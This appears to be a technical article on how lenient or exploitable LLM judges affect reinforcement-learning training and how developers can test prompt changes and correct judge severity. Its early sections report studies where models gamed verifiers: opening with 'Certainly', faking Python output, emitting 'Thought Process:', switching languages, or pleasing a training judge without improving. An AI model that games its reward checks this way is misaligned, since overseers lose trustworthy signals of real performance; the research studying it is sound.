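Some models don't behave as the J analysis predicts. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the test questions.

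### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that every flawed response has the same chance of passing. In practice, a judge may be easy to fool in a particular way, and training rewards the model for finding it. For example, a judge might pass 90% of sound responses and fail every flawed one, except that it always passes responses beginning with "Certainly". If 5% of flawed responses begin that way, J is about 0.85, and the judge appears to discriminate well. But the model can pass every time by beginning with "Certainly". Once it always does, J falls to 0 because flawed responses pass as often as sound ones.

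Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with this kind of weakness. When the verifier passed any response containing "Certainly", the Qwen model's accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote something that looked like Python code and then made up the output, rather than simply adding the word to its usual answers.

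The difference depends on whether the behaviour that comes with the trigger helps or hurts. Egashira and colleagues measured this by taking the untrained model's responses containing a given phrase and averaging the advantages a perfect verifier would have given them. They then used each of about 60 three-word phrases as a trigger in a separate training run. Phrases that were common at the start and associated with worse answers usually led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions. Common phrases associated with better answers led to a plateau, because the model still did the arithmetic but soon received full rewards whether or not it was right. Rare phrases associated with worse answers mostly disappeared and did no harm.

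The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes well. When one verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, the models' accuracy reached a plateau. When the researchers halved that range to allow errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, the verifier made fewer mistakes but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The models seem to have learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate.

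Systematic wrong rejections were usually less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid them. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. A judge that is harsh towards only one style of response may teach the model to change its style before it teaches anything else.

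A harsher judge can help if it makes a trick less reliable. When responses containing "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped using the trick and learned almost normally. However, a stricter threshold won't help against a trick that earns the highest possible score. Using a perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using one every second step.

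Models also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the AI judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

The problem can be harder to notice with rubrics. In Yang and colleagues' medical training runs, the judge that supplied the rewards and a stronger judge both scored the model on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Constant leniency can't explain the divergence, because it would shift the training judge's scores by the same amount throughout. The model seems to have learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers, although the stronger judge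 could also have become less accurate as the responses changed.

### Training with stricter and more lenient verifiers

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a strict judge prompt and once with a lenient one. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes covers 16 studies, but no entry describes this comparison. The closest experiments compare verifiers that differ in more than strictness.

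Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, graded by either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task), with five runs of 400 steps for each set. The original tests were more lenient and inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but this made almost no difference to what the model learned. On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

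Some of the stricter tests' extra rejections may have been wrong, since an audit confirmed real errors in only about 48% of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones. The model showed no sign of learning to exploit the lenient tests. That might change with larger models, longer training, or an AI judge that responds to persuasive wording.

In a comparison of two AI judges, training with the one that was worse at rejecting incorrect programs produced a much weaker model. Plesner and colleagues had either a 4-billion-parameter or a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model predict whether each program would pass its tests. Both judges recognized over 90% of the correct programs, but the programs that the smaller judge passed were less likely to be correct. With the larger judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With the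 smaller judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The study included only one run for each judge, and the judges differed in ability as well as leniency.

Other evidence suggests that a verifier can be too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 mathematical answers that an automatic checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. The checker often missed correct answers because of their format or notation. The researchers then added a small language model that reviewed only the rejected answers, so it could make the verifier more lenient but never stricter. This raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. The added reviewer could recognize equivalent answers that the checker missed, so the gain probably came from better discrimination as well as lower severity.

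## How to test a prompt change and correct for severity

A developer can first run the old and new versions of a judge's prompt on a fixed set of labelled responses, which shows whether the edit changed the judge's severity, its discrimination or both. Training one model under each version would show which gives the better reward, but it is slow and expensive.

### Choosing the responses

The test set needs sound, flawed and borderline responses. The sound and flawed ones provide the rates for d' and c. Borderline responses help locate the threshold because their verdicts change first when it moves, but they have no agreed label, so they don't belong in the calculation of d'.

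The test responses should resemble those the judge will score in use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several models scored machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals, but by 0.73 on 220 others, so the selected set understated the change.

Flaws should vary in subtlety. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, a different group from those behind the restaurant and medical studies) made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits kept the meaning, and others made the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by removing a hedge. Human annotators labeled each edit as harmless or harmful. At cutoffs where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. A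 test set with only blatant errors would miss this weakness.

The same paper found that simple programs using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. A developer should therefore check that length or formatting doesn't predict the labels. The test set should also allow a good judge to score well above one that always gives the same answer. In the summary-coherence task that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, a judge that always answered 4 would match 34.8% of the labels, and the best of 25 judges matched only 45.2%.

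### Running the comparison

1. Decide how large a change in discrimination would matter, and write it down.
2. Split the questions into two halves, keeping all responses to a question together.
3. Score every response with the old prompt, the new prompt, and the old prompt plus a neutral sentence of similar length. Use about three wordings of each and three calls per wording.
4. Run the old prompt again to measure how much its scores change by chance.
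5. Calculate c and d' for each prompt, or the average score and ROC area if the judge gives graded scores.
6. Resample whole questions at random, with replacement, about 2,000 times. Recalculate the differences between the prompts each time, and take the middle 95% as the interval.
7. On the first half, move the old judge's cutoff until its pass rate matches the new judge's. Compare the two judges on the second half.

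The neutral sentence shows how much any extra text affects the judge. When Zhang and Yang gave judges a list of facts about each proposal, general facts about the research area changed the gap between versions at least as much as facts about the proposal itself. The repeat run shows how much the results vary when the judge stays the same. Upgrading from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but scoring the proposals twice with the same version replaced 24% to 29%.

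Resampling whole questions allows for related responses and repeated calls.

### Matching the pass rates

In the earlier example, a rewritten prompt reduced the number of passes from 140 to 87. Raising the cutoff on the old judge's four-point scale also gives 87 passes, 67 of them sound and 20 flawed. If the new prompt also passes 67 sound and 20 flawed responses, it is no better than raising the cutoff. If it passes 80 sound responses and 7 flawed ones, it passes 13 more sound responses and 13 fewer flawed ones than the higher cutoff does, which is evidence of better discrimination.

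Chen and colleagues recommend asking a pass/fail judge for a graded score and applying the cutoff afterwards. Both prompts should ask for the score in the same way, since the request itself can affect the judge. If no cutoff gives the right pass rate, the developer can pass a random share of the responses at the boundary score.

### Reading the result

| Result | Severity | Discrimination | Comparison at equal pass rates |
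|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | Clear change | Change within the margin | Practically the same |
| Discrimination only | Little change | Clear change | New prompt better or worse |
| Both | Clear change | Clear change | New prompt better or worse |
| Compressed range | Scores bunch together | ROC area about the same, smaller gap between group averages | Same, if enough distinct scores remain |
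| Refusal to grade | Nearly every response gets one score, or none | ROC area near 0.5, unstable d' | No useful cutoff |
| Inconclusive | Any | Interval includes zero and extends past the margin | Too uncertain |

If only severity changed, the developer can keep the old prompt and move its cutoff. If discrimination improved, the new prompt is worth adopting, though its cutoff may need adjusting. If the scores are compressed into a narrow range, the judge needs a finer scale or clearer descriptions of the scores.

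Average scores can hide an improvement. Zhang and Yang found no reliable difference in average severity between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on 220 proposals, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. They classify this as a change in ranking that no single severity correction can represent. Gemma 4 also seems to discriminate better, since its scores correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges.

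Averages can also hide a failure. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its average was higher than the previous version's, so a developer who checked only the average would have concluded it was more lenient. The model could still list more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, and paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. Zhang and Yang suggest withholding a judge if more than half its scores are the same, a cutoff they set by convention.

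A judge may also return no score. The developer should count these cases separately, because treating them as failures would make a broken judge look severe.

### How many responses the test needs

With 100 sound and 100 flawed responses, the change in d' between judges A and B had a standard error of 0.29 when their errors were independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.8 here. The number of responses needed in each group is:

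n = 7.85 × V / (change in d')²

V is the variance of the estimated change multiplied by the number of responses in each group. At the pass rates of A and B, V is 8.2 if the two prompts' errors are independent and 4.1 if their correlation is 0.5. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both prompts score the same responses, and one response per question.

| Size of change or margin | Responses per group to detect the change | Responses per group to show any change is smaller |
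|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in d' | 130 | 140 |
| 0.3 in d' | 360 | 390 |
| 0.2 in d' | 810 | 880 |
| 0.05 in ROC area, starting from 0.82 | 250 | 310 |

A rise in ROC area from 0.82 to 0.87 corresponds to a rise of 0.3 in d'. Detecting an improvement of this size takes fewer responses with graded scores than with pass/fail verdicts.

The last column is for testing equivalence. A developer can call discrimination unchanged only if the 90% interval for the change in d' lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance. The figures give an 80% chance of passing this test if the true change is zero. The margin should be smaller than any change that would matter for training. With the threshold midway between the two curves, raising d' from 1.28 to 1.58 raises Youden's J from 0.48 to 0.57, which increases the average difference in reward by about a fifth. A developer who cares about a difference that size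 needs a margin below 0.3.

Zhang and Yang calculated their margins from the data, so they report only which effects they can rule out. In one test with 33 proposals, they could rule out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations and called the result inconclusive.

For a simpler question, such as whether the new prompt rejects more sound responses, only the responses with different verdicts matter. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable difference as 2.8 × √(share of differing verdicts / number of responses). If the prompts disagree on 10% of 100 sound responses, the smallest detectable difference is about 9 percentage points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, even if they all go in the same direction, so five sound responses changing from pass to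 fail and none from fail to pass are not enough.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that applying the discount for shared items to the sample size a standard calculator gives for a single group can produce a sample half as large as needed.

Much smaller tests can still detect serious failures. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 24 responses, with fixed numbers of sound and flawed ones, are enough to confirm that a previously working judge still works, but that is far too few to detect a change of 0.3 in d'.

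Labelling is likely to be the main expense. Running 720 responses through two prompts, with three wordings and three calls each, takes 12,960 model calls, which would cost about $54 at the average price in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

### Correcting severity with anchor essays

If an edit made the judge harsher, the developer can correct its scores using an anchor set of responses with trusted scores. Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Portuguese essays, using 100 as anchors and 400 others to check the results. The offset correction adds the same number of points to every score. The linear correction also stretches or shrinks the scale. The equipercentile correction gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human scores.

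The error in the table is the root-mean-square error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges. The last two columns show shares of all essays for one harsh judge, Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

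Most of the benefit came from the first few anchors. The offset correction reduced the error to 167 points with 10 anchor essays and 162 with 30. The offset and linear corrections differed by less than the margin of error.

The error remaining after correction is large. Human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. Before correction, the judges' average error was even larger. Their correlation with the human scores averaged about 0.51, and at that correlation even the best linear correction leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.51²), or about 155 points. More anchors would therefore hardly help, because the remaining error comes from differences between each judge's ranking of the essays and the human ranking, along with noise in the human scores.

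At a correlation of 0.51, any correction that gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human ones has an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.51)), or 178 points. That matches the error observed with the equipercentile correction, and it is a simpler explanation for the poor result than overfitting, which Sunkavalli proposes. More anchors therefore wouldn't reduce the error much.

With the offset, Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, down from 57%. Two trained raters scored one set of English essays. Measured against one rater's scores, the other rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while uncorrected AI judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

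### When a correction helps

None of these corrections can make a single judge better at ranking. An order-preserving correction depends only on the judge's score, so two responses with the same score stay tied, and a response can't overtake one that scored higher. If the correction also keeps different scores distinct, the ROC area stays the same. Zhang and Yang prove that when the responses are varied enough, no order-preserving correction of the old scores can reproduce the ranking of a new judge that weighs the criteria differently.

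A correction helps with a fixed cutoff. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 32.7% of proposals about whether they deserved at least a 6. Converting the old scores to the new scale reduced the disagreement to 19.1% but didn't change how well their top-30% selections matched. Similarly, in training, an offset has no effect when the algorithm subtracts the group mean, unless the reward also depends on a cutoff or a fixed penalty.

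Corrections also help when scores come from different versions of a judge. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would have lowered the same essays' scores by 133 points. In Sunkavalli's simulations, correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced the average false change to 0.1 points, and 95% of individual corrections were within 13 points.

To find out whether a correction is needed, a developer can have both versions score the same anchor essays and run a paired t-test on the differences. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Monitoring weighted kappa instead had only a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point change with 20 essays, and it wouldn't have shown the direction or size of the change.

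This monitor detects changes in average severity. A judge that becomes harsher on weak essays and more lenient on strong ones could pass it, so the developer should also track the ROC area or rank correlation.

### Estimating judge bias with a regression

A Bayesian regression can jointly estimate a judge's severity and the quality of the models it evaluates. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes this approach, and *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of method in detail. For graded scores, the regression in *Skewed Score* adds up separate effects for the grader, the model that wrote the response, the question, and the combination of grader and question, then uses thresholds to convert the total into a score. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

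The regression can also simulate the scores that equally severe graders would give. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders disagreed badly. It rose substantially once the simulation removed each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement had come from severity. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real judges behave.

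To test a prompt edit, a developer can treat the two prompts as two graders. A grader effect alone would capture only severity, so the regression also needs a term for discrimination. For pass/fail verdicts:

z(pass rate) = b₀ + b₁ × new + b₂ × sound + b₃ × new × sound

The variable "new" is 1 for the new prompt and 0 for the old one, and "sound" is ½ for sound responses and −½ for flawed ones. With this coding, b₃ is the change in d'. A flaw is still the signal, so b₁ is the change in c, and a negative b₁ means the new prompt is more severe. Going from judge A to judge B gives a b₁ of −0.84 and a b₃ of 0, and going from A to C gives a b₁ of −0.96 and a b₃ of 1.04. The developer can add effects for questions and wordings to account for related verdicts.

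Dubois and colleagues also describe a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects too small to matter. They mention a common default of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, but a range based on the effect on training is easier to justify.

### Combining several judges

As in training, severity matters when different judges score different responses. If every judge scores every response, subtracting each judge's average severity doesn't change how the responses rank by average score. Differences in how much of the scale the judges use still matter, because a judge with widely spread scores has more influence on the average.

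In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to combine the scores of ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The best combination explained 57.8% of the variance in the target ratings, compared with 49.8% for a plain average. Linear rescaling alone reached 54.4%, so more than half of the gain may have come from correcting the scale.

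Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores to simulate overly critical, overly generous or shifted scoring. The plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. The distortions kept each judge's ranking intact, so the experiment tested robustness to changes in severity, not to a loss of discrimination. They attribute the stability to the learned models estimating each judge's calibration during training. If a later prompt edit makes a judge harsher, the developer would need to refit the combination.

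The target ratings came from language models playing 14 personas, such as a professor or a child, so the study doesn't show how well the method predicts human ratings. The method also depends on accurate targets. When half the training personas had systematically biased or compressed ratings, the explained variance fell below 40%.

### Testing without trusted labels

Without labels, a developer can still measure how much harsher the new prompt is and check whether its scores bunch together and whether it ranks responses differently. If the old and new prompts' rankings differ no more than rankings from repeated runs of the same prompt, there is no evidence that discrimination changed. If they differ more, the developer can't tell from the scores alone which ranking is better.

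The consistency and reliability measures that Choi and colleagues use don't need labels either, but they can't show that the judge gives better work higher scores. Agreement among a panel of judges can't show this either, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

After the pass rates are matched, which requires no labels, an expert can find out which judge is better at that pass rate by labelling only the responses on which the new judge and the adjusted old judge disagree. In the earlier example, there could be as few as 26 of these among the 200 responses, 13 sound ones that only the new judge passes and 13 flawed ones that only the adjusted old judge passes. The expert shouldn't know which judge passed which response. These labels aren't enough to calculate either judge's d' or its overall rate of wrong rejections.

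A small random sample of labels can also correct a judge's estimate of how often a model succeeds. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that combining the labels with many judge scores can multiply the sample's effective size by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels can be as informative as about 133 labels without judge scores, and at 0.8, as about 278. The gain may differ when you compare two versions of a model, because they often succeed and fail on the same tasks.

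Without labels, a developer can't tell whether the judge is too harsh in absolute terms, whether its new rejections are correct, or whether a new ranking is an improvement. Adding known flaws to existing responses can partly substitute for labels, but it tests only the kinds of flaws somebody thought to add.
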